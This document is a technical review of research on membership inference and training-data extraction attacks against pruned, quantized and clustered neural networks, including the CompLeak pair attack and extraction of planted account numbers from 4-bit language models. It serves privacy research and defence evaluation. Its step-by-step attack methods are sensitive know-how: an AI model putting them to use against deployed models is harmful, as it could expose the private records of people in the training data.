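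Most of these results appear only as plots. An exception is the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 70% of its weights removed by L1 unstructured pruning. It had an AUC of 75.5%, meaning it ranked a random member above a random non-member about three times in four. When the data was divided unevenly, the AUC was between 71.6% and 72.7%.

Yuan and Zhang also tested an attacker who did not know how the target had been pruned and chose a pruning method and sparsity at random for the shadow models. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell, in relative terms, by 4.8% against ResNet-18 and 26.8% against VGG16. On the house-number dataset, it fell by less than 1%. An attacker with the model file rarely has to guess the method and sparsity, because they can count the zero weights or look at the layer sizes.

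### Comparing like with like

The main plots compare SAMIA's accuracy on pruned networks with Conf's accuracy on the originals. If SAMIA is the stronger attack, the pruned networks would appear to leak more even if pruning had no effect on leakage.

The mismatch could explain the whole result in one case. L1 unstructured pruning left the confidence gap of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 close to its original level, and Yuan and Zhang attribute the higher attack accuracy to a wider sensitivity gap. Conf does not use sensitivity, so SAMIA might have done better than Conf on the original network too. This case is therefore weak evidence that pruning increased leakage.

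Other evidence does not depend on the mismatch. Pruning increased the difference between training and test accuracy in most settings. The gap attack's accuracy depends only on that difference, so the same attack must have worked better on the pruned networks in those settings. If the difference grew from 20 to 26 points, for example, the attack's accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%. SAMIA also did little better than older attacks at 50% sparsity, where Yuan and Zhang always found an increase, so the mismatch should matter least there. The experiments by Duddu and colleagues, which used a single attack, support the same conclusion.

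Yuan and Zhang ran each experiment only once. Chance could have reversed the ranking of any two similar networks, but it is unlikely to explain a pattern across so many settings. They also measured average attack accuracy, so their results don't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

Overfitting probably explains why Yuan and Zhang's results disagree with those of Wang and colleagues. Both teams trained on the private records while pruning or afterwards. Wang and colleagues selected networks on which an attack did badly, and several of these were slightly more accurate on new images than the originals. Yuan and Zhang fixed the sparsity in advance and mostly got networks that were more overfitted. Pruning can therefore reduce leakage when an engineer selects networks for low leakage, but the ordinary procedure does not.

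### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that go through several rounds of pruning and fine-tuning. To reach a final sparsity v in r rounds, each round removes this share of the remaining weights:

1 − (1 − v)^(1/r)

Pruning a network to 60% sparsity in five rounds means removing 16.7% of the remaining weights each round. Each round included up to 21 passes through the training data, for up to 105 additional passes in total. All eight attacks in one comparison were more accurate on these networks than on networks pruned to the same sparsity in a single step. LiRA also found more members as the number of training passes grew.

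This supports the view that repeated exposure to the records causes the extra leakage. It does not show that removing weights contributes, because Shang and colleagues did not compare their pruned networks with unpruned ones, which might leak just as much after 105 more passes.

They do give exact results at 60% sparsity for networks with only standard protection against overfitting:

| Network and data | Test accuracy | Conf | SAMIA |
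|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 51.5% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
| Fully connected, Location | 64.1% | 86.6% | 90.7% |

The SAMIA column overstates the leakage. The published CIFAR split has 22,500 members and 8,250 non-members, so an attack that labeled every record a member would score 73.17%. SAMIA and three other attacks scored exactly 73.17% on one heavily protected ResNet-18, while Conf fell to 52%. SAMIA's 80.2% in the first row is therefore only about 7 points above that baseline, and the two columns are on different scales. The networks are also badly overfitted. A well-trained ResNet-18 classifies well over 90% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly and would probably leak less.

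Fang and Kim (2026), in *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights*, took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, pruned it in one step and fine-tuned it. Accuracy held up even at very high sparsity, but the gap between training and test loss did not close, and at 90% sparsity the test loss was higher than before pruning. Most membership attacks depend on this gap, but Fang and Kim did not attack these pruned networks, so the evidence is indirect. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *CompLeak*, also conclude that compression makes leakage worse.

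Neither Shang and colleagues nor Fang and Kim report how many members LiRA or RMIA finds at a 0.1% false positive rate before and after ordinary pruning, so the evidence on pruning is weaker than the evidence on quantization.

### Why removing unimportant weights leaves the leakage

Pruning removes the weights that matter least for accuracy, but these are not necessarily the weights that leak the least about which records were in the training data (the members). Fang and Kim scored every weight for its importance to both accuracy and leakage. To score accuracy, they multiplied each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight) and added up the absolute values over many training records. To score leakage, they computed the same sum while training the network to keep its predictions on members and forget how to classify other images.

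Most weights had low scores for both leakage and accuracy, and ordinary pruning deletes these. Weights with high leakage scores usually had high accuracy scores too, with a correlation of 0.83 across all the weights of ResNet-18 and 0.94 in its convolution layers. When Fang and Kim removed the leakiest weights, accuracy collapsed and fine-tuning could not restore it.

The scores correlate partly because both multiply a gradient by the same weight, and because the training behind the leakage score still rewards correct predictions on members. The collapse in accuracy is better evidence that the two kinds of weight overlap.

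Sparsity can reduce leakage if it targets the weights most responsible for it. Zhang, Hu and Wei (2024), in *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning*, measured how strongly each weight affects the difference in loss between members and non-members. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the top 20% of weights accounted for 89% of the total effect. A training penalty that pushed these weights towards zero sharply reduced the difference. Because the penalty acts gradually, the rest of the network can adjust, which may be why accuracy did not collapse as it did when Fang and Kim deleted such weights outright. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) reports that, in language models, removing selected neurons weakened membership attacks more than removing the same number at random.

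### Which records pruning affects most

An average can hide large changes for a few records. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the images whose classification changes most under pruning. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity level, removing weights gradually during training, and found the most common label these networks gave each test image. They called an image a "pruning identified exemplar" if that label differed from the most common label given by 30 unpruned networks.

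| ImageNet networks | Test accuracy | Exemplars among 50,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.7% | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.5% | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.9% | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.0% | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.6% | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 2,019 |

Rounding to 16 bits (last row) hardly changes a network, yet it produced about 2,000 exemplars. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of 30 networks for each method, and two such groups may disagree about this many images by chance. The smaller counts may therefore not reflect the effects of compression. Only the counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are clearly higher than 2,000.

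The affected images, or exemplars, were difficult to classify. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. In a study, 85 people judged that 20% of the exemplars had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged that 44% of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

Atypical and mislabelled images are also the kind that networks tend to memorize when they appear in the training data. The results from Hooker and colleagues do not show that pruning erases memorized records, because they come from test images, which the networks had never trained on. A pruned network might get worse at unusual new images while fine-tuning keeps it accurate on the unusual images in its training set. That would widen the gap between members and non-members for unusual people in particular,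 and make them easier to identify as members.

Shang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about memorized records. They estimated a memorization score for each record by dividing the training data into four or five parts and training a network on each. The score compares the prediction of the network that saw the record with the average prediction of the others. It is a rough estimate, because each network saw only a fraction of the data. They then attacked the pruned networks with LiRA and measured its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate:

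| Pruned network and data | Records with low scores | Records with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| VGG16, CINIC-10 | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Fully connected, Location | 30.3% | 46.2% |

Memorized records therefore remain the most exposed after pruning and fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues did not run the attack on the unpruned networks, so it is unknown whether these records are more exposed than they were before. Finding out would require LiRA scores for the same records before pruning, after the weights are deleted and after fine-tuning, as well as scores from an unpruned network given the same extra training.

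## Attacks that compare several versions of the same model

An attacker who can query two versions of a model may learn far more about its training data than from either version alone. In the most striking test, at a 0.1% false positive rate (FPR), an attack identified 3.4% of the training records from a full-precision image classifier, 3.2% from an 8-bit version, and 81.0% when it compared the two versions' outputs. The gain was this large only for some networks, and it may come more from retraining the 8-bit version on the private records than from rounding.

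These results come from *CompLeak*, a paper by Li and colleagues at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and two other Chinese universities, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026.

### How an attacker gets two versions

Developers often publish a model in several sizes so that users can trade accuracy for speed. Li and colleagues give two examples from the model-sharing site Hugging Face: MobileNetV2 with 32-bit or 8-bit weights, and TCL Research Europe's image classifier ResNet50-D, unpruned or at pruning levels of 25%, 37% and 56%. An attacker might also copy a compressed model from a phone app and query the original through the company's online service.

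*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) had already studied a similar problem, in which attackers see a model before and after an update with new data. In *CompLeak*, however, every version comes from the same records.

Li and colleagues assume a well-equipped attacker, who:

- sees the probability that each version gives to every class;
- knows the network's architecture and how the developer compressed it;
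- knows the correct label of each target record;
- has other data from the same source as the training data.

Someone who has both model files easily meets the first two conditions. But an online service might return only a label, and data resembling a hospital's private scans could be hard to find.

### Results for one version and for pairs

The main experiments used VGG16, an image classifier, trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Li and colleagues made the 8-bit version with quantization-aware training (QAT). To prune the network, they removed the weights closest to zero and fine-tuned it on the full training set. For weight clustering, they sorted each layer's weights into 4, 8 or 16 groups.

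They first ran six established attacks on each version separately. RMIA was the strongest. They then attacked each compressed version together with the original. The last two columns give the share of members found at 0.1% FPR:

| Version | Test accuracy | RMIA, this version alone | Pair attack, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 3.4% | – |
| 8-bit | 74.1% | 3.2% | 81.0% |
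| 70% pruned | 73.7% | 3.1% | 42.1% |
| 90% pruned | 73.2% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| 16 clusters | 73.7% | 3.2% | 67.2% |
| 4 clusters | 70.8% | 3.1% | 28.5% |

On its own, each compressed version leaked about as much as the original or slightly less. The pruning result is useful because Li and colleagues ran the same attack before and after pruning. They also found that whether pruning increases or reduces leakage can depend on overfitting. In a badly overfitted ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 70% test accuracy, pruning 80% of the weights raised one attack's accuracy from 65.6% to 68.5%. In a better-trained ResNet-18, with 89% test accuracy, the same amount of pruning lowered it from 60.3% to 57.8%. This supports overfitting as the reason earlier pruning studies disagreed.

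The pair attack works as follows:

1. Train a shadow model on similar data, then compress a copy of it in the same way as the developer did. This avoids the mismatch between shadow models and target that may have affected some quantization studies.
2. Query both shadow versions about each record. Sort the original's class probabilities from highest to lowest, and put the compressed version's probabilities in the same order.
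3. Join the two lists, with or without the correct label, and train an attack classifier to recognize members from them. The strongest was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
4. Query the two real versions about the target record and give the joined lists to the attack classifier.

The test involved 8,000 members and 8,000 non-members. RMIA would therefore identify about 270 members using the original model, and the pair attack about 6,480 using the original and the 8-bit version. Each would also wrongly flag about eight non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, 26% of the candidates flagged by RMIA would be members, compared with 89% for the pair attack.

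### Why members and non-members change differently

A network can be confident about a picture because it trained on it or because the picture is easy to classify. Comparing the network's output with that of a second version helps an attacker tell these cases apart. Suppose the original network gives the correct label a probability of 95% for two pictures, one from its training data and an easy one that it didn't train on. In a pruned version, the probability falls to 85% for the training picture but only to 94% for the other. The larger drop helps the attacker identify the training picture.

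Li and colleagues measured such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each record is

KL = the sum, over all classes, of p × log(p / q)

where p is the original's probability for a class and q the compressed version's. With only two classes, the member in the example scores 0.051 and the non-member 0.001. In a MobileNetV2 trained on TinyImageNet, pruning 40% of the weights changed the predictions for members more than those for non-members.

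A further experiment confirms that the change in output between versions is itself informative. Li and colleagues gave an attack classifier only the correct label and the distance between the two versions' probabilities. On a MobileNetV2 with its weights grouped into 8 clusters, the classifier identified 36.7% of members at 0.1% FPR, compared with 5.8% for the best attack tried on either version alone.

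Li and colleagues suggest that a compressed network has too little capacity to keep fine details of individual members, while its performance on new pictures barely changes. This explanation doesn't fit the VGG16 results well. Rounding to 8 bits discards little detail, yet the 8-bit version revealed the most. The 90%-pruned and 4-cluster versions discard much more and revealed the least.

### Adding more versions

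Li and colleagues designed a larger attack for someone who has the original model and several compressed versions. It runs the pair attack on each compressed version, then gives the scores and the record's loss in each version to a small neural network. The extra versions help because the pair attacks make different mistakes. For example, the pair attacks that used the 80%-pruned and 90%-pruned versions of VGG16 disagreed about roughly 22% of records.

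Without the original, the attacker can't run the pair attacks and uses the compressed versions' class probabilities instead. These are the shares of members found at 0.1% FPR:

| Compressed versions available | With the original | Without the original |
|---|---|---|
| Four pruned | 61.3% | 2.6% |
| Three clustered | 72.7% | 1.1% |
| Those seven and the 8-bit version | 95.7% | 8.8% |

When Li and colleagues used the original model alongside pruned versions, the attack results rose steadily with each pruned version added, from 40.2% with one to 61.3% with four.

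Li and colleagues also call the results without the original a significant improvement, but their baseline is SAMIA, which found at most 1.3% of members in any single version. RMIA found 3.4% in the 60%-pruned version alone, more than the larger attack found with all four pruned versions. The larger attack clearly beat RMIA only when it used the full set of eight. A developer who publishes compressed versions but withholds the original therefore seems to reveal much less about the training data, at least to these attacks.

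### Networks where the comparison failed

The pair attack did not always help. The results below are again for 0.1% FPR, and those for the Location records come from a July 2025 version of *CompLeak*. The third column gives the original model's accuracy on its training data, and the fourth gives the best result reported for an attack on one version.

| Network and data | Compressed version | Training accuracy | One version | Pair |
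|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Mini-ImageNet | 8-bit | 91.7% | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| MobileNetV2, TinyImageNet | 8-bit | 78.9% | 5.1% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 100% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60% pruned | 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Fully connected, Location | 70% pruned | 100% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

On the two CIFAR networks, the pair attack had higher average accuracy than the attacks on one version but found fewer members at the strict error rate. This contradicts the claim in *CompLeak* that comparing versions consistently works better.

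Huang, Li and colleagues prove in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) that access to another model never weakens the best possible attacker, so the poor results on the CIFAR networks reflect the limits of this attack.

Li and colleagues suggest that compression's effects on members and non-members differ more when the images are complex. That may be part of the reason, since CIFAR images are smaller than those in Mini-ImageNet, but CIFAR-100 has as many classes. Training accuracy fits the results better. The comparison gave a large gain on the two networks that had not fully learned their training data, and a modest gain or none on the three that had.

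### Text classifiers

Li and colleagues also attacked two language models, BERT and GPT-2, after fine-tuning them to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They pruned six layers from BERT and one from GPT-2. For quantization, they rounded the finished models to 8 bits without retraining.

| Model and measure | Original alone | Original and pruned | Original and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
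| BERT, attack accuracy | 83.7% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| BERT, members found at 0.1% FPR | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-2, attack accuracy | 79.6% | 80.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-2, members found at 0.1% FPR | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Each figure is for the best of the attacks tried. Pairing the original with a pruned version gave small, inconsistent gains, and pairing it with the 8-bit version gave none. Li and colleagues don't expect their method to work on large models that generate text, because membership attacks on those usually do little better than guessing.

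### Does compression cause the leak?

The large gains might come from compression, from having any second model, or from the extra training that usually accompanies compression.

Li and colleagues tested the second possibility. They trained four more full-precision VGG16 networks, varying settings such as the learning rate, training length and random seed, and paired each with the original. These pairs revealed 12% to 17% of members. A second model can therefore expose several times as many members as the original alone, even when neither is compressed. Pairing the original with its 70%-pruned version (42.1%) or its 8-bit version (81.0%) revealed far more. All four extra networks together revealed 20.6%, compared with 61.3% for the four pruned versions.

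Huang and colleagues, who include several of the *CompLeak* researchers, also found that attacking several models together can reveal more members than attacking one, even without compression. They trained three networks on the same photographs of faces, one each to estimate age, gender and race. At a 1% false positive rate, the best attack on a single network found 5.1% of members, and an attack on all three found 10.5%.

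Li and colleagues conclude from the VGG16 comparison that the additional leakage comes mainly from compression. But unlike the four extra networks, the 8-bit and pruned versions started from the original's weights and trained on the same records again. Isolating the effect of compression would also require giving a copy of the original the same extra training at full precision, and they report no such test.

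The extra training may be responsible for this leakage. Li and colleagues had stopped the original's training early to limit overfitting, so VGG16 and MobileNetV2 could still learn more about their members. The CIFAR networks already classified nearly all of their training images correctly, so further training had less to change. Extra training could also explain why the original helps the attacker so much, since it is the only version from before that training. If the amount of compression were the cause, comparing a 60%-pruned version with a 90%-pruned one should have revealed much more than it did.

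The text classifier results support the same conclusion, because the 8-bit versions were not retrained and gave the attacker no advantage. Li and colleagues recommend post-training quantization (PTQ) for this reason. The text classifier evidence is weak, however, because the models and the task were different, and BERT's accuracy on its members fell by 33% after quantization.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues pruned 80% of a ResNet-18's weights and fine-tuned the network on only some of its training records. When they used 10% of the records, the pair attack was 64.2% accurate on those records and 61.0% on the rest. When they used 90%, the figures were 61.8% and 61.4%. Retraining on a record therefore exposes it more, but by only a few percentage points in this network, which had already fitted its training data closely.

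RMIA found no more members in the 8-bit VGG16 than in the original, which seems to count against this explanation, since extra training should make members easier to recognize. The two are compatible if the extra training shifted the predictions for members slightly but consistently. Such a shift would be hard to see in one version because some pictures are much easier to classify than others. Comparing a version with the original it came from cancels out most of this variation in difficulty and makes the shift visible.

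This would also explain why the 8-bit version revealed more than heavily pruned ones, since severe compression adds unrelated changes that hide the shift. A separately trained network differs from the original in many unrelated ways too. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, give a formula in which similar models add little. For k models that leak equally, with a correlation ρ between their leakage signals, it reduces to

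amplification = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Two unrelated models double the strength of the evidence, while two with a correlation of 0.9 raise it by only 5%. The formula covers an attacker who adds up evidence from each model, but not one who looks for a difference between two nearly identical models, as the pair attack can.

Rounding alone could help a black-box attacker, although it cannot help the best possible attacker who already has the original weights. Fu and colleagues expect comparison attacks to gain little where quantization barely changes a network's behaviour, as with their 6-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They also note that *CompLeak* tested only 8-bit quantization. Until someone repeats the VGG16 test with extra full-precision training and with PTQ, the 81.0% is best read as the leakage from publishing a model before and after QAT on private records, not as the effect of 8-bit storage.

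### Which records become exposed

Li and colleagues looked at the records that an attack on the original model misclassified but the pair attack classified correctly. On both Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, most of these records were members of the training set. Li and colleagues did not report how many records changed from correct to incorrect.

For the pruned CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues also estimated how useful each training record was with KNN-Shapley, a score of how much the record helps a simple classifier that labels each new picture by its most similar training pictures. The newly exposed members tended to score higher than members in general, and the researchers conclude that compression exposes "high-value" members.

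High value here means useful for classification rather than sensitive. A picture that helps to label similar pictures is probably fairly typical, so comparing versions of a model may expose ordinary people whom other attacks miss, as well as the unusual people who are usually most at risk. The evidence is thin because the scores come from one network, on which the pair attack worked poorly at low error rates.

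### Publishing versions more safely

A developer who tests each version separately would miss this risk, because the original and 8-bit VGG16 look fairly safe when RMIA is run on each one alone. The developer needs to test together all the versions an attacker could obtain, including older ones that users have kept.

Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning compressed versions on separate data from the same source, or using post-training quantization to avoid fine-tuning. Both would remove the extra training on private records, but neither has been tested directly on VGG16. Li and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which weakened the pair attack but did not stop it.

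Another proposed defense is to return only the predicted label. As partial support, Li and colleagues cite a version of RMIA that uses only the correct label's probability from each model. Its accuracy was 67.1% on the original and the 70%-pruned VGG16 together, hardly better than the 66.9% on the original alone. But this attack multiplies the evidence from the two versions and doesn't look for a change between them, so another attack might do better with the same probabilities.

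Huang and colleagues tested attacks on their three face networks when the networks returned only labels. They queried each network with 30 slightly altered copies of a picture and recorded how often the label stayed the same. The combined attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the best attack on one network and 92.5% for the combined attack with full outputs. Hiding probabilities therefore reduces leakage across models but doesn't prevent it.

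## Extraction of text from compressed language models

Language models stored in 8 bits still reproduce nearly all the training passages that they reproduced at full precision. At 4 bits, they lose between about a sixth of those passages and all of them, depending on the model, the quantizer and how the model learned the text. Membership test results also change little at 8 bits, but at 4 bits they can differ greatly from the extraction results for the same model.

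### How reproduction differs from membership

Unlike membership inference, extraction gives the attacker a record they did not already have, such as a phone number or a page of a private letter. It also needs less access, because the attacker only has to send a prompt and read the reply, while most membership attacks need the model's probability for each token.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes the usual test, in which the model receives K tokens of a training text and must reproduce the next L exactly. Generation is usually greedy, meaning the model always picks the most probable next token. A match doesn't always prove memorization. In one example, Pythia 6.9B correctly expanded the abbreviation of a liver enzyme, which it could have learned from many medical texts.

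Exact matching can also miss partial leaks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests models on messages from the energy company Enron and separately counts how often a model gives the full email address, only the username, or only the domain.

A greedy test allows one attempt, but an attacker can sample many different replies. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed for a probability p of at least one success is

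n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied this measure to a model with 140 million weights. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA flagged most strongly as members, 713 were members. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A record can therefore be easy to identify as a member even when it is almost impossible to extract.

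Membership attacks can still help extract unknown text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) found that these attacks ranked candidate passages little better than the model's own probabilities did, but were more useful for confirming which candidates were genuine.

### Known passages at several precision levels

In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (July 2026) tested how quantization affects passages that a model is known to have memorized. The models came from Pythia, an open family trained on the Pile, a public text collection. An earlier study, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, provided lists of 64-token passages that each model had memorized.

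Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted an extraction as successful only if greedy generation reproduced all of the next 32. The five precision levels were 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit and two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4, which space their 16 allowed values differently. As a control, Sasi measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

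| Weights | Version | Passages reproduced | Share surviving | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Full precision | 75.6% | – | 12.27 |
| | 8-bit | 73.4% | 97% | 12.48 |
| | 4-bit NF4 | 29.4% | 39% | 17.33 |
| | 4-bit FP4 | 17.6% | 23% | 21.22 |
| 410 million | Full precision | 83.4% | – | 8.88 |
| | 8-bit | 81.0% | 97% | 8.98 |
| | 4-bit NF4 | 22.8% | 27% | 15.35 |
| | 4-bit FP4 | 13.2% | 16% | 20.59 |
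| 1 billion | Full precision | 83.0% | – | 7.58 |
| | 8-bit | 82.6% | 99.5% | 7.60 |
| | 4-bit NF4 | 59.6% | 72% | 7.90 |
| | 4-bit FP4 | 46.0% | 55% | 8.32 |

A simple 4-bit quantizer that Sasi wrote as a check gave results between those of NF4 and FP4 on the two larger models. Oddly, the full-precision models reproduced only 76% to 83% of the passages on their own lists, and Sasi does not explain why.

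Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorized passages faster than it reduces general ability, but still leaves too many of them to count as a privacy defence, especially in larger models.

### Does memorized text fade first?

The claim about faster erasure rests on a selectivity ratio:

s = log m / log c

Here m is the share of passages that survive quantization, and c is the original model's perplexity divided by the quantized model's. For the 1-billion-weight model in NF4, m is 0.718 and c is 7.58 / 7.90 ≈ 0.96, so s is about 8. Sasi interprets any s above 1 as a sign that memorization is fading faster than ability. Every 8-bit and 4-bit version scored between 1.5 and 8.

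Even if memorized text is no more fragile than other text, s can exceed 1, because m depends on getting 32 tokens right in a row while c is an average per token. A model with a 99% chance of getting each next token right completes 0.99³² ≈ 72% of passages. At 97%, it completes only 38%, so a small loss of accuracy removes nearly half the matches.

Suppose the model samples its tokens instead of generating greedily, and quantization multiplies the probability of every correct token by the same factor c. The probability of a full 32-token match is then multiplied by c³², which gives s = 32. Against that benchmark, Sasi's values of 1.5 to 8 would mean that memorized passages survived better than ordinary text. But Sasi's test uses greedy generation, which still produces the correct token as long as it remains the most probable, so 32 isn't the right benchmark. A benchmark of 1 isn't right either,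 and without a suitable one the ratio can't show whether memorized passages or ordinary text degrade first.

Sasi also measured how many tokens the models reproduced correctly before their first mistake. For the 410-million-weight model, the average fell from about 28 at full precision to about 12 in NF4. If mistakes were equally likely at every token, a drop in per-token accuracy from 99.2% to 93% would be enough to cause this. The loss is therefore less drastic than the disappearance of 73% of passages suggests. Twelve correct tokens may also be enough to reveal a name and part of a phone number.

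The claim that quantization is not a privacy defence does not depend on the ratio. When quantized to NF4, the largest model had only 4% worse perplexity and still reproduced 72% of the passages it had reproduced before quantization.

### Membership in the same family of models

The evidence that larger models keep more is weaker, because it comes from only three model sizes. The share surviving in NF4 is 39% for the smallest model, 27% for the middle one and 72% for the largest. The dip may be peculiar to the middle model, whose perplexity rose by 73% in NF4, compared with 41% for the smallest model and 4% for the largest.

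Membership inference, which tests whether a sample was in the training data, shows a similar drop in success. In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked Pythia models using 1,000 code samples from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. They measured success by AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing. When the attack compared the target's loss with that of another language model, storing the target's weights in 4 bits lowered the AUC from 64.0% to 59.7% for a model with 160 million weights and from 67.1% to 60.4% for one with 410 million. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the AUC fell by only 2.4% in relative terms.

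Extraction and membership risk therefore changed in the same direction at 4 bits, and both changed most in the 410-million-weight model. 8-bit storage made almost no difference to either. Haque and colleagues call the drop in membership risk at 8 bits significant, but a typical change was from 64.91% to 64.80%, which is statistically detectable and too small to matter in practice. They did not report how many members the attacks found at a 0.1% false positive rate, so the effect on the most exposed samples is unknown.

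Across all the Pythia versions, those that were better at completing code also leaked more, with a correlation of 0.94 for one attack. Model size probably explains most of this, since the correlation was even higher among the full-precision models alone. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that quantization trades quality for privacy. Similar patterns appeared in two other model families, CodeGen and GPT-Neo.

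### Pruning

Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, covered a wider range of sizes. They removed the smallest weights from each layer of five Pythia models and checked 5,000 passages from the Pile, with prompts of 50 to 500 tokens. These are averages over two levels of pruning:

| Weights | Share removed | Passages reproduced, before → after | Share surviving | Perplexity, before → after |
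|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 10–15% | 0.65% → 0.16% | 25% | 24.41 → 28.45 |
| 410 million | 15–20% | 1.0% → 0.38% | 38% | 14.78 → 19.63 |
| 2.8 billion | 20–30% | 1.5% → 0.69% | 46% | 9.32 → 9.92 |
| 6.9 billion | 30–40% | 1.8% → 1.2% | 67% | 8.23 → 8.95 |
| 12 billion | 35–45% | 2.2% → 1.6% | 73% | 7.42 → 8.06 |

The larger models kept more of their memorized passages even though pruning removed a larger share of their weights. This supports the idea that compression erases less from larger models, although the compression here was pruning, not quantization.

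The individual figures are unreliable. The unpruned 410-million-weight model should be the same in both sets of results, but it reproduces about 1.5% of passages in those for lighter pruning and about 0.5% in those for heavier pruning. The counts are also small, since 1% of 5,000 passages is 50. The steady trend across five sizes is more convincing than any single row. Gupta and colleagues conclude that pruning protects against membership inference, but they ran no membership attacks.

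Pruning only the attention layers, the parts of the model that let each token draw on earlier ones, reduced memorization the most. In the largest model, it cut the memorization rate from 2.2% to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.79.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found a less damaging way to prune attention. Attention layers consist of many units called heads, and the researchers removed heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, removing 374 of 1,024 heads had these effects on 20,000 memorized passages:

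| Heads removed | Passages reproduced | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| 374 at random | 4,751 | 17.20 |
| 374 chosen as unneeded | 3,500 | 6.73 |

Removing that many heads erased most of the passages no matter which heads were removed, but whether the model still worked depended on the choice. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using Wikipedia text and tested the model on other Wikipedia text, so abilities that this text doesn't test may have suffered more.

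Neither study describes fine-tuning the pruned models on the original text, the step that appears to increase leakage in pruned classifiers. Both used general pruning rules, whereas some defences target the neurons that hold private data.

### Personal records under different 4-bit quantizers

Two quantizers that use about the same number of bits can leave very different amounts of memorized text. In September 2026, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, studied a common case, in which an organization fine-tunes a small language model on its own emails and then compresses it to 4 bits. Their test worked as follows:

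1. Write 100 fictitious business emails, each with a random 10-character reference number, a 12-digit account number and a date. Repeat a quarter of them 3 times each in the training data, and the other quarters 10, 30 and 100 times.
2. Mix them with 3,000 real Enron emails and fine-tune the model for five passes through the data.
3. Quantize the model.
4. Give it each planted email up to the words "Confidential reference number:" and count a success if it continues with the correct 10 characters.

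Because the numbers are random, a correct answer is strong evidence of memorization.

The quantizers differ in whether they use calibration data. Q4_K_M, a format for the popular program llama.cpp, uses only the weights. AWQ runs sample text through the model and gives more precision to the channels that respond most strongly. GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. Kapelinski and Kreutz calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on 128 passages from the Enron training emails.

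The table shows the share of planted emails extracted when fine-tuning updated every weight:

| Model | Runs | Original, 16-bit | Q5_K_M, 5-bit | Q4_K_M, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3 | 30.3% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 5 | 26.6% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3 | 30.3% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
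| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

AWQ leaked least on every model. In the 1-billion-weight Llama, the 8-bit version leaked exactly the same emails as the original. GPTQ, tested only on that model, leaked none in three runs, while Q4_K_M leaked 5.3% in the same runs. AWQ leaked 0 out of 500 on this model and Q4_K_M leaked 20, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. Even with up to 100 sampled replies per email, the AWQ version leaked at most one of 100 numbers, while the original leaked 30.

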